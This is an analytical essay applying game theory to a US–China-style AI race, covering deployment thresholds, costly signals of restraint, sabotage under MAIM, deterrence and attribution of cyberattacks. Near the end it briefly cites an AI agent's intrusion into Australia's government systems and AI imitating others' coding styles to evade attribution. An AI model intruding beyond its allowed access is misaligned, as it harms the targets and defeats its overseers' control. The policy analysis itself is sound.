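The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a state leads or holds back, so it does not affect the choice, and leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds back avoids the disaster and gets zero, so it will strike first only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. The table uses *I* = 10 and π = 0.5.

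| Loss in a disaster | Prize needed to deploy first in the AI race | Prize needed to strike first in a nuclear standoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |

When the loss is 100 and the prize is between 20 and 120, each state deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A state will deploy for even smaller prizes if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of safety at 50% and the rival's at 45%, it will deploy for a prize of 10 when the loss is 100, and for any prize when the loss is 200. In this case, fear of a larger loss makes the state more willing to deploy.

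This result follows from the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys. If the rival would instead also hold back permanently with probability *h*, the threshold becomes (*I* + *h*(1 − π)*D*)/π, so even a small chance of mutual restraint makes the size of the disaster matter again. With *h* at 20%, the prize needed to deploy first is 40 when the loss from a disaster, *D*, is 100, and 220 when it is 1,000.

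Tan acknowledges contrary results. A 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon finds stable cooperation when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan attributes the difference to the players in that model choosing before the race begins. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. These models differ mostly in whether a rival has already deployed its AI or can still choose not to.

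Tan's players also cannot sabotage each other. If each could stop the other's deployment with probability *s*, the threshold would be *I*/((1 − *s*)π), which is 40 when *s* is 50% and 200 when it is 90%. Sabotage would discourage deployment by making the prize less certain, but the threshold would still not depend on the size of the disaster.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections. According to Tan, inspections reassure a state that learns its rival is years from success, but a lagging state that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

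### Promising not to dominate

The leader could instead try to convince its rival that it would not abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models this as a signalling game. State A will soon be strong enough to dominate state B, and only A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. A sends a costly signal, then B decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, A decides whether to dominate B.

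| Signal | When A bears the cost | Can it reassure B? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever happens | No |
| Instalments | Later, whether or not A dominates B | No |
| Public promise | Only if A breaks it | Yes, if the cost is at least A's gain from dominating |
| Deposit with a third party | At once, but A gets it back if it keeps its word | Yes, on the same condition |

Simply spending money fails as a signal because an aggressive A has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war, and will pay whatever the restrained one would. The other two signals work by making domination unprofitable for both types of A, but the potential loss has to be very large. Embarrassment over a broken promise is unlikely to outweigh control of the world, so Patell and Guest consider deposits, such as AI chips housed abroad that the owner uses remotely and the host could destroy.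 They concede that a state powerful enough to dominate others might take its chips back.

Governments also change. If a restrained A may turn aggressive with probability *p* before it gains its advantage, B stays at peace only when

$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}$$

where *c* is B's cost of war and *V*<sub>B</sub> its loss under domination. With a cost of 20 and a loss of 100, the limit is 20%. A 5% chance each year that new leaders or new temptations turn A aggressive reaches that limit in the fifth year. Patell and Guest stress that real rivals would be less certain that A will succeed. If B puts the chance at one half, the limit doubles to 40% and the reassurance lasts nine years.

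The game gives B no option short of war, and adding one changes the result. Suppose B could instead sabotage the project, with a 50% chance of stopping it and an expected loss of 2, including any retaliation. B would sabotage it once *p* passed 8%, which happens in the second year. A promise good enough to prevent war for nine years would therefore prevent sabotage for only one. By lowering the expected loss from sabotage and making it acceptable, MAIM would make restraint harder to believe in.

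### The end of the race

Suppose that in each period there is a 40% chance that one side wins outright and the game ends. The continuation probability *w* is then 0.6, and the race lasts two and a half periods on average. With the standard payoffs, a rival can expect these totals:

| What the rival does | Against tit-for-tat | Against permanent punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Refrains throughout | 7.5 | 7.5 |
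| Attacks once, then refrains | 7.7 | 5 |
| Attacks in every period | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Tit-for-tat again fails by a small margin at this *w*. To deter the raider, a reply must cost it 2/0.6, or about 3.3, which is 11% more than the 3 that the original attack cost the victim. If both sides reply at this ratio of 1.11, a mistaken attack leads to larger and larger replies for as long as the race lasts. Whenever the chance of the race ending is above one third per period, any reply large enough to deter is too large to let mistakes die out.

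Permanent punishment still deters attacks, and its usual defect, that one accident sets off retaliation for the rest of the game, matters less in a short race. If each move has a 1% chance of being an accidental attack, the chance of any accident before the race ends is about 5%, compared with 17% at *w* = 0.9. The 5% of pairs that had an accident would keep retaliating until the race ended.

The result is fragile, though. It holds only if the race could always continue for another period. If both governments knew the race would end within five periods, neither would have a reason to hold back in the fifth, so restraint in the fourth would earn nothing, and so on back to the first. The result also assumes that it doesn't matter who wins. Suppose victory is worth 50, the race has a 40% chance of ending in each period, and attacking a peaceful rival raises the attacker's chance of winning by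 five percentage points if the race ends in that period. This adds 1 to the temptation. Permanent punishment then requires a *w* of at least 0.6, which is exactly its value here, so it would fail if the prize were slightly bigger.

Deterrence is easier with other payoffs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the case for racing but illustrate it with a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0. With those payoffs, tit-for-tat would deter at *w* = 0.5, though they warn that only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Resilience could also shift real payoffs in favor of deterrence. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a more resilient AI industry as a source of stability. If backups cut an attacker's gain from 2 to 1 and the victim's loss from 3 to 2.5, tit-for-tat would deter at any *w* above 0.4. MAIM, by contrast,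 depends on projects staying vulnerable.

### Faster attacks and faster replies

A period in these games is the time a government takes to reply. If the race has a 5% chance of ending each month, *w* is 0.6 for a government that needs ten months to prepare its reply and 0.95 for one that needs a single month. Tit-for-tat then deters if replies take less than about eight months. If the chance is 20% per month, the limit is under two months. AI that speeds up cyberattacks would strengthen deterrence by making replies faster, unless it speeds up the race as much.

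Speed also leaves less time to find mistakes. If corrections arrive at random after three weeks on average, about as long as the Solar Sunrise investigation took, a government that waits 30 days before replying will catch 76% of its errors, and one that replies after three days will catch 13%. If AI also made investigations ten times faster, the three-day reply would again catch 76%. The share of errors caught therefore depends on whether AI speeds up investigation as much as it speeds up retaliation.

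The evidence on this consists of arguments and a few incidents, and it includes no measurements of how quickly AI-run defenders detect or trace an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival was breaking an agreement, though they call the idea speculative. They also list attacks on the software that handles faulty chips, which would damage the system engineers use to tell a breakdown from sabotage. Rendall and colleagues think AI could improve cyber defence and help to monitor arms control, but they also expect it to help attackers. They warn that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

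Attribution looks more likely to get worse than to improve. Wildeford expects advanced AI to imitate other countries' coding styles and operating habits, and the investigators of the 2026 break-ins in Taiwan could not establish which model the attackers had used. The main counterargument, which Rendall and colleagues report as a hope, is that AI advisers would be less prone than people to the biases and emotions that distort judgement in a crisis.

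Most of the arguments suggest that the time to reply will shrink. Rendall and colleagues expect automation to shorten decisions while overwhelming officials with AI-generated data. Slow human institutions may still delay replies. If a government learned of a rival's attack as late as Australia's government learned of the OpenAI agent's intrusion, the delay would both protect the peace and weaken deterrence.
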